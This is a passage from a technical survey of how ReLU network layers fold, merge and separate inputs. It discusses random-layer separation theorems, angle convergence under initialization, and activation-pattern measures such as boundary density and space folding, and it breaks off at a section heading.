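This fold is one-to-one, unlike the many-to-one folds of Montúfar and colleagues. Inputs merge only when the next matrix adds the two entries to tell the classes apart, because the sum is |x|, which is the same for x and −x. So a network can make a class accessible without merging any inputs, and then merge inputs when it reads out the class.

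Keup and Helias call this kind of mapping injective, which is true of a single crease. When several units fold the data at once, inputs can still merge wherever too few units stay on. The three-unit layer from the previous section, without biases, shows both effects. Let one class be the disc of radius 1 and the other a ring that begins at radius 1.2:

| Input | Class | Output of the three units | Sum |
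|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | disc | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | disc | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1.2, 0) | ring | 0, 0, 1.04 | 1.04 |
| (0, −1.2) | ring | 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 |

At distance r from the centre, the sum is between 0.87r and r. It is at most 1 on the disc and at least 1.04 on the ring, so a flat boundary at 1.02 separates the classes completely. The layer still merges some inputs within each class, and it moves some points from different classes closer together. For example, (0, −1) and (0, −1.2) start 0.2 apart and end 0.14 apart.

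Keup and Helias trained a network with three hidden units on a disc-in-ring problem of this kind, which they call the "2d-egg". A flat boundary in the hidden layer put 100% of the disc and 96.8% of the ring on the correct side. In the input plane, this boundary is a triangle with rounded corners. More hidden units would give a polygon closer to a circle. They expect N + 1 units to be enough for an approximate solution in N dimensions.

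Keup and Helias found only one method that solved the problem without spare dimensions. A network with two units in each of seven layers cut the ring into pieces and pushed them aside, one piece per layer. For a ball inside a shell, the cuts would have to spiral around the ball as if peeling an orange, which takes many more layers. A layer can also straighten corners in the line between two classes by flattening the data directly, but this works for about a half-circle and not for a closed circle. Keup and Helias conclude that folding is much more efficient than either method, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous calculation to support this, because such a calculation would require assumptions about what realistic data look like.

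Each further layer folds an object that is already folded, so the number of edges can grow exponentially, as it does when folding paper. A theorem about paper states that one straight cut can separate any straight-sided shapes drawn on a sheet if the sheet is first folded suitably. A classifier's final flat boundary resembles that cut. Keup and Helias suggest that an N-dimensional version of the theorem could explain why wide ReLU networks can represent arbitrary class boundaries, but they leave the proof to future work.

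### Looking for creases in a trained network

High-dimensional creases are impossible to see in a plot, so Keup and Helias looked for indirect signs of them in networks that classify poker hands. Each input is ten numbers that give the suits and ranks of five cards, and the ten classes range from a worthless hand to a royal flush. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each and about 12,000 parameters in total. Keup and Helias trained them on the complete data set of about a million examples. A linear classifier does little better than chance on this task. The network that the paper shows in detail made training errors only in three difficult classes (flush, straight flush and royal flush).

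One sign is the number of dimensions the representations spread over. If the input has ten numbers, the representations in the first hidden layer spread over at most ten dimensions before the ReLU, because an affine map can't add dimensions. The creases made by the ReLU can then bend the data into more dimensions. Keup and Helias compared the data before and after the ReLU using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary, and found a strong increase in dimensionality across the hidden layers.

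A second sign is the distribution of a unit's values before its ReLU, called its tuning curve. If a crease exposes an inner class, that class's values should lie close to zero, where the unit switches on, and the surrounding class's values should peak on each side with a dip between. Many units in the trained networks had tuning curves like this for at least one class, while the curves in untrained networks were close to a single bell shape. A standard measure of departure from a single peak also tended to be higher across ten trained networks than for random layers. This evidence is weakened by the fact that suits and ranks take only a few values, so a unit that responds mainly to one or two cards can have several peaks for that reason alone. The paper lists this as a limitation.

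Keup and Helias then silenced ten units at a time. Accuracy fell considerably when the units had large dips and only slightly when they had small ones. The intact networks averaged 0.97 on a measure that weights classes equally and leaves out the three difficult ones. The experiment shows that units with large dips matter more to the classification, but not that the creases they make are the reason, since these units may also carry more information of other kinds.

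The results did not confirm the prediction about angles. Units that create useful creases should have intermediate angles to the data. Units with large dips did, but so did units with small dips. Keup and Helias suggest that the layers were too narrow for a difference to appear. With ten-dimensional data in a layer of 100 units, a random angle is about 72 degrees, which is already intermediate. They also suggest that training may leave unnecessary creases in place because they do not reduce separability. A much wider layer, where random angles would be close to 90 degrees, would be a better test.

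### What random layers can separate

ReLU layers can make classes linearly separable even when their weights and biases are random, so only the final flat boundary has to be fitted to the data. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* that two such layers, if wide enough, will with high probability make any two bounded sets with a gap between them linearly separable. The proof assumes normally distributed weights and uniformly distributed biases.

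The proof divides one of the two sets, P, into small pieces and shows that, for each piece, some units in the second layer are positive on the whole piece and zero on all of the other set, Q. The sum of these units is zero on Q and positive everywhere on P, so a threshold between the two separates the sets. In the one-dimensional example, ReLU(x − 0.75) and ReLU(−x − 0.75) are both zero on the inner class, and each is positive on one piece of the outer class.

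In general, a single layer can't meet the condition directly. If Q surrounds a piece of P, no flat boundary has that piece on one side and all of Q on the other. The first layer gets around this by separating individual points. For any p in P and q in Q, a random unit has a reasonable chance of being zero at p and clearly positive at q. This chance is roughly proportional to the gap divided by the range of the biases. With enough units, every pair has some that do this. The sum of all first-layer units that are zero at p is then zero at p and positive on all of Q. So after the first layer, a flat boundary exists between each point of P and all of Q, though not yet between the two sets.

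The layer also roughly preserves the distances between nearby points, so the result for p also holds for a small piece around it. The second layer has enough random boundaries that some fall between each piece and Q. The biases are essential because without them, every first-layer boundary would pass through the origin, and none could separate two points on the same ray from the origin.

The layer widths that the proof requires depend on the gap between the sets, on how many small balls it takes to cover them, and on their *mean width*, which is how far a set extends in a random direction on average. The mean width is about √d for a unit ball in d dimensions and at most of order √(log N) for N points in that ball. The first layer's width grows only with the logarithm of the number of balls. The second layer's width grows exponentially with the square of the mean width, because a random boundary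 is likely to cut through a large set. In the worst case this is exponential in d, but for data in a few low-dimensional subspaces the exponent depends mainly on the dimension of those subspaces. A small ball inside a sphere, the high-dimensional version of the disc in the ring, also avoids exponential growth in d if the ball's radius is at most about 1/√d.

*Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proves that a single random layer is enough to make bounded sets linearly separable. The proof uses a weaker condition on the units. For finite sets, it orders the points by distance from the origin and requires each point to have a unit that is positive there and off at all points of the other class that are no farther out. Such a unit always exists, because a flat boundary can cut off a small cap, containing the point, from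 the ball of points no farther out. The unit may also be on at points of the other class farther out, but the output weights can compensate for this. If they are chosen from the innermost point outward, each new weight only has to be large enough to outweigh those already chosen, and it never causes a point farther in to be misclassified.

This escalation makes the guaranteed margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest representation, extremely small. For ten points in the unit ball in three dimensions, with a gap of 0.2, the formula gives a margin of about 10⁻³¹. A width of nearly 900 million units is sufficient for separation with 99% probability. Far fewer should be enough in practice, because in nine dimensions a flat boundary can divide ten representations in general position into any two groups.

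Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, extend the theory to unbounded classes and reduce the second layer's dependence on the data's dimension. They assume that each class consists of finitely many convex pieces, and that the directions from a piece of one class to a piece of the other never include both a direction and its opposite, even in the limit.

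| Result | Classes | Random layers | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirksen and colleagues | bounded, with a gap | two | exponential in the squared mean width, for the second layer |
| Ghosal and colleagues | bounded, with a gap | one | exponential in the dimension or in the squared mean width |
| Liu and Yang | convex pieces, possibly unbounded, with a gap and a limit on directions | two | proportional to the squared mean width of the set of directions between pieces, for both layers |

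The last row still contains an exponential, which depends on the gap, the number of pieces and how tightly the directions between them cluster. These are fixed in the table. Liu and Yang also show that dependence on the squared mean width is unavoidable. For one family of classes, a layer that is too narrow will probably map two points from different classes to the same representation, and no later layer can then distinguish them.

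Quite small layers were enough in their experiments. They arranged four flat, rounded pieces in 1,024-dimensional space, with pieces of the same class diagonally opposite. As they increased the squared mean width from 0.05 to 3, the layer sizes that succeeded in at least 190 of 200 random draws rose from 8 and 12 units to 56 and 256. When they held the squared mean width near 0.5 and increased the dimension of the data from 32 to 512, layers of 16 and 24 units were enough every time.

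Zhang and colleagues also claim to show that wider random layers are more likely to improve separability, but their theorem only gives an upper limit on the probability of an improvement. That limit rises with width, but the probability itself could still be zero. Their assumptions in fact make it zero, because they require a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to average to zero. Such a matrix must always be zero, and so must its largest eigenvalue, which is their measure of separability after the layer, so separability cannot improve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove the lower limit that their claim needs.

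None of these results depends on moving the classes far apart. In the theorem of Liu and Yang, the first layer increases the distance between points of different classes by at most half. The results depend on where the creases fall, and random creases can fall in the wrong places. Liu and Yang give the example of three parallel strips in the plane that extend forever to the right, with the middle strip in one class and the outer two in the other. The gaps between the strips are 0.5 wide, yet with probability one, random ReLU layers of any fixed depth and width fail to make the classes linearly separable.

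Far enough to the right, none of such a network's boundaries cross the strips, so it applies a single affine map to all three. This map sends a point in the middle strip to the midpoint between the images of two points in the outer strips, so no flat boundary can separate it from both. Two chosen units, ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), make the middle strip separable by creasing the plane along its centre. Random weights have zero probability of producing a crease exactly parallel to the strips.

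## What random layers do before training

Training starts from random weights, so a trained network may show convergence or separation that was already there before training. Random networks are therefore a baseline for judging trained ones, which Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) call a "null model" in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*.

A standard choice for ReLU networks is *He initialization*, which draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU, which on average removes half of the squared length of a layer's output. If the layers have no biases and are all equally and very wide, the random fluctuations average out and each representation keeps almost exactly the length of its input, so only the angle between two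 representations changes.

### The angle rule

Let θ be the angle between two inputs x and y. A unit's response to x and y depends only on the part of its weight vector that lies in their plane, and this part is equally likely to point in any direction in that plane. The unit is on for x if that direction is within 90 degrees of x, and on for y if it is within 90 degrees of y. The directions that turn it on for both span an arc of π − θ radians. Within that arc, if the direction makes an angle φ with x, the unit's outputs for x and y are proportional to cos φ and cos(φ − θ).

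The inner product of the two representations adds up the products of these outputs over all units. In a very wide layer, it is proportional to the integral of cos φ cos(φ − θ) over the arc, which is ½(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ). Dividing by the value for identical inputs, π/2, gives the cosine of the new angle:

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

In *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Jakub and Nica (2023) derive the same rule from averages over correlated normal variables. For perpendicular inputs, the rule gives cos θ′ = 1/π, so the angle after one layer is 71.4 degrees. The next two layers reduce it to 60.4 and then 52.8 degrees. For small angles in radians, θ′ is approximately θ − θ²/(3π), so the fraction lost in each layer is proportional to the angle.

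| Angle between the inputs | After 1 layer | After 10 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 71.4° | 29.4° | 4.8° |
| 10° | 9.8° | 8.4° | 3.5° |
| 1° | 0.998° | 0.98° | 0.84° |

A hundred layers shrink a 90-degree angle by a factor of almost 19 but a one-degree angle by only 16%. All three pairs move closer together in absolute terms, but the closest pair moves apart relative to the typical distance between inputs. The 90-degree pair can represent that typical distance because unrelated inputs with many dimensions are often nearly perpendicular. For inputs of equal length, the distance within the one-degree pair rises from 1.2% to 17% of the distance within the 90-degree pair.

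The rule applies only to directions. Without biases, doubling an input doubles its representation in every layer, so x and 2x never merge. Jakub and Nica's description of deep random networks as approaching a constant function is therefore true in this setting only for inputs of the same length.

### Why curves keep their length

*Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* proves that, under He initialization, the expected length of a curve of inputs hardly changes with depth, even though the inputs align. For example, a quarter circle joining two perpendicular inputs of length 1 is 1.57 long, and its endpoints are 1.41 apart. After 100 very wide layers, the curve is still about 1.57 long, but its endpoints are only 0.085 apart.

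Both results follow from the same behavior. A layer shrinks very small angles by a negligible fraction, so each tiny piece of the curve keeps its length. But as the layers crease the curve, its pieces point in increasingly different directions, so the changes from one end to the other mostly cancel, as they did for −3 and 3 in the small network.

The theorem also covers networks of limited width. The expected length is multiplied by approximately

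√(n_out/n_in) × exp(−⅝ × the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers)

and by a constant close to one. With equal input and output dimensions, 20 hidden layers of 100 units retain about 88% of the length, and 20 layers of 10 units retain about 29%. In simulations with 500 random networks for each architecture, the average lengths closely followed the prediction.

An earlier result that seemed to contradict this relied on an incorrect bound. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) stated that expected curve length grows exponentially with depth. For weights of variance σ²/n, its lower bound grows by a factor of about σ per wide layer, or 1.41 under He initialization. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* points out that the bound is missing a 2 in the denominator, and the original authors confirmed the error. The corrected factor is about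 σ/2, or 0.71 under He initialization, so the bound no longer implies growth.

Curves grow exponentially if the weights are large enough. Multiplying all weights and biases by c multiplies the length by c at every layer, so the actual growth factor in a wide network is about σ/√2. *Trajectory growth lower bounds for random sparse deep ReLU networks* (2019) simulated this by following the straight line between two MNIST digits through 100 random networks with 784 units per layer. At a weight variance of 4/n, the line grew by a factor of about 1.5 per layer, close to the predicted 1.41. Setting a random half of the weights to zero halves the average variance, which lowers the predicted factor to 1, and the measured factor fell to about 1.

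This growth doesn't move any two inputs farther apart relative to the typical distance between inputs, because larger weights in a ReLU network without biases scale all representations by the same factor and leave the angles between them unchanged.

### Ordered and chaotic phases

Saturating activation functions such as hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which flattens out near −1 and 1, limit how long a representation can become. Poole and colleagues studied very wide random tanh networks with weight variance σ²/n and random biases. They found that the lengths of representations settle at a fixed value, often within four layers, while the angle between two representations takes about 20 layers to settle.

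The *stretch factor* is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two very close inputs. It equals σ² times the average squared slope of the activation function. If it is below one, the network is in the *ordered phase*, where all inputs converge. If it is above one, the network is in the *chaotic phase*, where nearby inputs separate until the angle between them reaches a stable value.

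A random network in the chaotic phase can also bring distant inputs together. The biases add the same vector to every input's representation, which makes representations more alike, while the weights and the activation function make them less alike. When the two effects balance at an angle below 90 degrees, pairs that start at a smaller angle move apart and perpendicular pairs move together. After enough layers, all pairs are about equally far apart, so the angles no longer indicate which inputs were similar.

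For ReLU, half of the units have slope one and the rest have slope zero, so the stretch factor is σ²/2. When the weight variance is below 2/n, differences shrink and any random biases dominate, which gives an ordered phase. Above 2/n, squared distances between nearby inputs grow by a factor of σ²/2 per layer, but squared lengths grow at least as fast, so the angles between inputs still shrink. Plain ReLU therefore has no chaotic phase like that of tanh, where representations separate while their lengths stay fixed.

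Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) found in *Deep Information Propagation* that random networks can be trained when information about the input can travel through all their layers. There is no limit to how deep it can travel at the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases, known as the edge of chaos. They link the ordered phase to vanishing gradients, which shrink exponentially on their way back through the layers, and the chaotic phase to exploding gradients, which grow exponentially. He initialization puts ReLU networks at this boundary, where the angle between two inputs still shrinks, but only in proportion to one over the depth.

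### Limited width

Real layers have a limited number of units, and the random fluctuations from one layer to the next accumulate. For small angles and n units per layer, Jakub and Nica derive the approximation

ln sin²θ′ ≈ ln sin²θ − 2θ/(3π) − 2/n.

The first two terms on the right reproduce the rule for very wide layers. The last term shrinks the angle exponentially with depth, multiplying it by an extra factor of about e^(−1/n) at each layer. A network with as many layers as units per layer therefore reduces a small angle by an additional factor of about 2.7. With 256 units per layer, the last term shrinks the angle more than the wide-layer rule does once the angle is below about 2 degrees.

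The angle θ between two inputs shrinks faster in a typical random network than the average angle over many networks does, because the fluctuations at each layer multiply. For example, factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1, but their product is 0.75. Jakub and Nica checked the formula on 5,000 random networks with 256 units per layer, using two inputs 0.1 radians apart. It predicted the average of ln sin²θ well, while the rule for very wide layers overestimated it.

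The calculated variance of ln sin²θ across random networks, where θ is the angle between two inputs, increases by about 8/n per layer of n units. After 100 layers of 256 units, a small angle can easily be 2.4 times larger or smaller than its typical value. A single untrained network is therefore an unreliable baseline for a deep, narrow architecture.

To see whether this alignment matters for training, Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures on each of three image data sets. Architectures with smaller predicted angles at the last layer tended to have lower test accuracy. But this correlation doesn't show that small angles cause the lower accuracy, because each training run used only one pass through the data, and deep, narrow networks can be hard to train for other reasons.

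### Residual connections and normalization

A *residual connection* adds a block's input to its output. *An Optimal Control and Dynamical Systems Perspective*, the subtitle of *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019), reflects its broader subject, but it also notes that researchers have extended the order-to-chaos analysis to residual networks. The effect on angles follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a block computes x + sF(x), where F is a random ReLU layer followed by a random matrix, scaled so that F(x) is as long as x. In a very wide network, x and F(x) are nearly perpendicular, so

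cos θ′ = (cos θ + s² cos θ_F)/(1 + s²),

where θ_F is the angle that the ReLU layer alone would produce. With s = 1, the cosine rises by only half as much as in a plain layer, and perpendicular inputs end up 81 degrees apart instead of 71. If a network has L blocks and s² is 1/L, the whole stack aligns inputs less than one plain layer does. Residual connections therefore slow convergence but don't reverse it.

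A leaky ReLU layer with a slope of a for negative values also raises the cosine between two inputs, by (1 − a)²/(1 + a²) times as much as an ordinary ReLU layer. This factor is 0.98 for a slope of 0.01 and 0.2 for a slope of 0.5, so only a large slope makes much difference. Jakub and Nica cite work showing that a slope chosen to suit the network's depth can keep the angle from vanishing.

Normalization can have the opposite effect, depending on what it does and where. Dividing each representation by its length leaves angles unchanged, but it merges x and 2x in a network without biases. Subtracting a representation's mean over all units after the ReLU changes the angles too. ReLU outputs are never negative, so all representations share a large common component, and subtracting the mean removes it. For very wide layers, the angle rule becomes

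cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ − 1)/(π − 1).

When the mean is subtracted after each ReLU, perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular and small angles grow by about 21% per layer. Two inputs one degree apart are about 6.5 degrees apart after ten layers, and with enough depth they become nearly perpendicular. This gives a random ReLU network a chaotic phase. Subtracting the mean just before the ReLU has almost no effect, because the values there already average about zero.

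*Batch normalization* instead subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of inputs. When applied before the ReLU, it removes the component that the previous layer's representations share. If the batch is large and most of its inputs are nearly perpendicular, this gives approximately the same rule.

### Judging a trained network against this baseline

Convergence alone is therefore no evidence of learning. Suppose pictures of the same class start 60 degrees apart and pictures of different classes start 90 degrees apart. Ten very wide random ReLU layers reduce these angles to about 26 and 29 degrees. All the pictures have converged, and those of the same class are still closer together, although the network has learned nothing about the classes.

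However, the contrast between the classes has weakened. If all the pictures have the same length, the distance within a class has risen from 71% to 89% of the distance between classes. The angle rule couldn't explain a fall in this percentage in a trained network of the same design. Separation in a trained network also needs to be compared with a random network, because nearby inputs move apart in random tanh networks and in random ReLU networks with some forms of normalization.

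A stricter comparison uses pairs of inputs with the same lengths and the same starting angle between them. A very wide layer with independent random weights leaves all such pairs about equally far apart, whatever the pictures show. If the same-class pairs among them consistently end up closer together than the different-class pairs, the weights must favor some directions over others.

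## Evidence from activation patterns

A realistic network has too many regions to list, but a single forward pass gives the activation pattern of any one input. Researchers can then compare two inputs by the *Hamming distance* between their patterns, which is the number of units that are on for one input and off for the other. This measure needs no reference scale, because doubling a unit's output and halving its outgoing weights changes the distances between activation vectors at that layer but doesn't turn any unit on or off. However, a pattern records only whether each activation is positive, not how large it is.

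### Boundary density

Black and colleagues predicted that a trained network would have more region boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. But inputs of different classes tend to be farther apart, and a longer segment between two inputs crosses more boundaries whatever their classes. They therefore divided the Hamming distance between the two inputs' activation patterns by the ordinary distance between the inputs, which gives the *boundary density*.

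Their test used InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. For each image, they recorded the activation vector at a hidden layer (40,768 entries at the late layer inception5a) and the states of the units from that layer to the output. They then divided the density for each pair of images by the average over all pairs.

In the trained network, the density was lower on average for images of the same class than for images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). An untrained network did not have a lower density within classes. In the trained network, the gap grew in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues' explanation is that two pictures of dogs may share few of the lines and curves that early layers respond to, but both contain fur and a dog's face, which later layers respond to.

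This doesn't show that training placed boundaries between the classes, because dividing by distance doesn't fully remove the effect of distance. In a very wide random layer without biases, a share θ/π of the units differ between two inputs of length 1 separated by an angle θ. For a same-class pair 60 degrees apart, a third of the units differ over a distance of 1. For a different-class pair 90 degrees apart, half of them differ over a distance of 1.41. The density is therefore 6% higher for the different-class pair, although the layer is untrained. If training only brought same-class activations closer together, the density within classes would fall for the same reason.

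The untrained network can't rule this out because it was unusual. In another experiment, Black and colleagues noticed that its activations converged on the same output even when the inputs and early activations differed. They suspected that the batch normalization in their version of InceptionV1 was the cause but did not investigate. A better test would compare same-class and different-class pairs that are equally far apart at the layer where the measurement starts.

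Comparing only the endpoints also misses any unit that switches and later switches back. In the small network from the first section, −3 and 3 have the patterns (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which differ in two units. But the path from −3 to 3 has four switches, because the second-layer unit also turns off at −1 and back on at 1.

Black and colleagues also estimated the density at positions along an arc from one image's activation vector to another's, using 150 random points near each position. On a path through several other classes, the density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed often, but they call this trend relatively weak. Averaged over 200 paths, the density in the lower layers rose near the middle, which they attribute to the path leaving the range of typical activations. In later layers, the curve was flatter and the density fell along the path.

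### Scaling an activation vector

If boundaries mark changes of meaning, then gradually scaling an activation vector up or down should change the predicted class mainly where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues tested this at an early layer, inception3a, and found only partial support.

The density peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin, as if a shell of closely packed boundaries surrounded the origin. The peak also appeared for directions made of random noise, so it doesn't depend on what an image shows, but it was absent in the untrained network. As the factor grew, the vector crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times. Black and colleagues conclude that boundaries may mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

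The predicted class can change within a single region because one output can overtake another. Suppose the outputs for "cougar" and "cheetah" are t + 3 and 2t when the factor is t. The prediction changes from cougar to cheetah at t = 3, even though no hidden unit changes state.

### Patterns that turn back

As you walk along a straight line, your distance from the starting point always increases. The Hamming distance from the starting pattern can decrease, because a unit may return to its earlier state. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, turned this into a measure. They sample points along the segment between two inputs and record the states of all hidden units at each point. The *space-folding measure* is

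1 − (greatest Hamming distance from the start)/(total Hamming distance travelled).

For the path 00, 01, 11, 10, the distances from the start are 0, 1, 2 and 1, so the greatest distance is 2. Each of the three steps changes one unit, so the total is 3 and the measure is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. As the input moves from −3 to 3, units in the small network switch four times, and the pattern differs from the starting one in at most three units, so the measure is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

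The measure is zero exactly when no unit switches more than once along the sampled path. If every unit switches at most once, each switch increases the pattern's distance from the start by one, so the greatest distance equals the total number of switches. If some unit switches more than once, the total is larger than the number of units that ever change. The distance from the start can't exceed that number, so it is always less than the total.

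A network with one hidden layer shows no folding, because a straight line crosses a first-layer unit's flat boundary at most once. Only units in later layers can switch several times along the line.

This also means that the space-folding measure can be zero when a network merges inputs. For example, a network with the hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them without a further ReLU, maps −3 and 3 to the same number, but its measure is zero. The measure can also be positive when a network merges nothing. Suppose we add two units to the second layer of the small network that copy the two first-layer values. The representation now determines x, so all inputs stay distinct. But from −3 to 3 there are six switches and a greatest distance of five, which gives a value of 1/6.

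### CantorNet and handwritten digits

Lewandowski and colleagues first applied the measure to CantorNet, a hand-built network whose decision boundary resembles a fractal. CantorNet repeatedly applies the function max(−3x + 1, 0, 3x − 2), which folds the interval from 0 to 1 by mapping each outer third onto the whole interval and the middle third to zero. With one application, the measure for a short path was 0 when they counted only first-layer units and 1/2 when they counted units in all layers. With two applications, the measure for a horizontal line across the whole square was about 0.7.

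They then trained networks on MNIST with 60 hidden units each, ranging from two layers of 30 to ten layers of six. For each pair of digit classes, they followed about a million paths between test images. They discarded the paths without folding and took the median of the maximum folding values on the remaining paths. Combined over all digit pairs, this median rose with depth (correlation 0.987).

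That correlation comes from six architectures and one random seed. Lewandowski and colleagues tried five seeds, but only two produced networks with the accuracy they wanted, and they report the correlation for the better one. The total number of units was fixed, so the deeper networks were also narrower, and the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

Networks that trained poorly had much lower folding values, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that folding helps a network generalize to new inputs. The series gives mixed support for this. Folding increased with depth, but accuracy fell from above 95% in networks with up to five layers to around 85% in the ten-layer network. A poorly trained network may also differ from a good one in many ways besides folding.

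In larger networks, the typical values hardly changed, but far more paths had some folding:

| Hidden layers | Share of paths with folding |
|---|---|
| 2 layers of 30 units | 35% |
| 2 layers of 300 units | 97% |
| 3 layers of 20 units | 44% |
| 3 layers of 200 units | 99% |

The larger number of units could by itself explain this increase, because a path counts as folded once any single unit switches twice. If 30 second-layer units leave 65% of paths unfolded, then 300 independent units, each equally likely to switch twice, would leave 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%. Real units are not independent, but the resulting estimate of 99% folded paths is close to the observed 97%. The share of folded paths therefore depends heavily on network size and gives little information about how strongly a network folds its inputs.

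### How many regions a line can cross

The measure's accuracy depends on the sampled points. In a network with N hidden units, the line between two inputs can cross more than N regions, because a deep unit can switch more than once along it. For example, the small network has three units, but the line from −3 to 3 crosses four regions, not counting the single point x = 0. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that N sampled points are enough because two patterns differ in at most N places, but they wrongly infer from this that the line crosses at most N regions.

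The correct limit grows much faster with depth. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of affine pieces along a line is at most the product of (width + 1) over all hidden ReLU layers. Along any piece where no unit in the earlier layers switches, each of a layer's n units switches at most once, so the layer cuts the piece into at most n + 1 parts. For two layers of 30 units, the limit is 31 × 31 = 961 instead of 60. For ten layers of six units, it is 7¹⁰, about 282 million.

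Actual networks stay far below this limit. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work on networks with standard random weights, in which the average number of pieces along a line grew roughly in proportion to the number of units. For most lines, a few times N points may therefore be enough if the points are well placed. Equally spaced points can land repeatedly in a large region and skip several small ones.

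Skipped regions can raise or lower the measure. If the true path is 00, 01, 11, 10 and the sample misses 11, the greatest distance is 1 and the total is 1 + 2 = 3, so the measure doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. If the sample misses 01 as well, only 00 and 10 remain and the measure is 0.

*The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, March 2025), a sequel, proposes sampling that adapts to the network. The method halves any step that changes more than one unit, until the step changes only one or reaches a minimum length. A step that changes no unit cannot have skipped a region, because regions are convex and both ends lie in the same one. A step that changes one unit can still miss another that switches on and off again along the way.

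The sequel also shows that the measure depends on direction. Along the path 000, 111, 001, the greatest distance from the start is 3 and the total distance is 5, so the measure is 1 − 3/5 = 2/5. In reverse, the greatest distance from the start is 2 and the total is still 5, so the measure is 3/5. Reversing a path doesn't change whether it has any folding, because a unit that switches twice in one direction also switches twice in the other.

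The sequel needs an extra condition for its proposition that the measure is zero exactly when the Hamming distance from the start never decreases. Along the path 00, 01, 10, this distance never decreases (0, 1, 1), but the measure is 2/3. The proposition holds if each step changes only one unit. The adaptive sampling is meant to ensure this but can't guarantee it, because several units may switch at exactly the same point.

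Lewandowski and colleagues found higher folding values between digit classes than within them in networks that generalized well. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for boundary density, because segments between classes are usually longer and so give units more chances to switch twice. They also extended the measure to smooth activation functions such as GELU by recording whether each activation is positive, but with a smooth function, inputs that share a pattern no longer share an affine map.

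Finally, they propose adding a penalty for low folding to the training objective, but they did not test this. They replace the maximum in the formula with a smooth approximation so that gradient-based training can use the formula. The Hamming distances remain a problem because they jump between whole numbers, and their gradient is zero between jumps.

### Information about the label

None of these counts reflects what a task requires. Merging −3 and 3 is harmless if the task is to find a number's absolute value, but it makes finding the sign impossible. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, a preprint from October 2026, distinguishes these cases by measuring information about a label.

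The *mutual information* between a label Y and some observation is how much the observation reduces uncertainty about Y on average. A label with two equally likely values carries one bit, so an observation that always reveals the label provides one bit. Let Π be the region an input falls in and T its representation at some layer. Then

I(Y; T) = I(Y; Π) + I(Y; T | Π) − I(Y; Π | T).

The left side is the information the representation contains about the label. The first term on the right, *routing information*, is what you learn about the label from the region alone. The next, *within-region information*, is what the representation adds once you know the region. The last, *routing loss*, is what the region would add if you knew only the representation.

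The information that Π and T together give about Y can be added up in two orders. Starting with the region gives I(Y; Π) + I(Y; T | Π), and starting with the representation gives I(Y; T) + I(Y; Π | T). The formula follows because these two sums are equal.

Suppose x is equally likely to be any number from −2 to 2 and the network computes |x|. Its first layer has the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so the region determines the sign of x. The following table gives each term in bits for two labels.

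| | Label: sign of x | Label: whether x is between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing information | 1 | 0 |
| Within-region information | 0 | 1 |
| Routing loss | 1 | 0 |
| Information in the representation | 0 | 1 |

In both columns, the same merger destroys the only bit of information about the sign and no information about the size. If the network has the extra unit ReLU(20|x| − 20), as in the first section, the region also shows whether x is between −1 and 1. The bit in the right-hand column then counts as routing information instead of within-region information.

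Routing loss is positive only if two regions send inputs to exactly the same representations and the labels of those inputs are distributed differently in the two regions. A wide layer that brings inputs from different regions extremely close together without merging them can therefore have a routing loss of zero, even if no later layer could reliably separate them.

### The dispute over measuring information

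In the *information bottleneck* view, learning is a trade-off between keeping information about the label and discarding information about the input. To test this view, researchers must estimate both quantities inside trained networks from a finite sample of high-dimensional vectors, and they have long disagreed about how to do it. They often divide each activation's range into bins and count how often each combination of bins occurs.

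*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis* credits Saxe and colleagues and Goldfeld and colleagues with showing that such estimates depend mainly on the choice of bins or added noise. It goes too far in describing I(Y; T) as ill-defined for deterministic networks with continuous inputs. If there are finitely many labels, I(Y; T) can't exceed the information in the label, as the preprint's own appendix points out. The information between the input and the representation does become infinite in a deterministic network whose representations vary continuously.

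Binning also makes the measured information depend on the scale of the activations. If each bin is one unit wide, activations of 0.2 and 0.8 fall in the same bin and count as identical. Multiplied by ten, they become 2 and 8 and count as different, although the multiplication adds no information. Measured information can therefore fall simply because representations have moved closer together relative to the bin width.

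A piecewise-affine network divides its inputs into regions without any such choice. We can then estimate routing information by running labelled inputs through the network and counting how often each label occurs in each region. This counting works only for the routing term and can't estimate the routing loss, which would measure how much label information a merger destroys.

### Experiments with routing information

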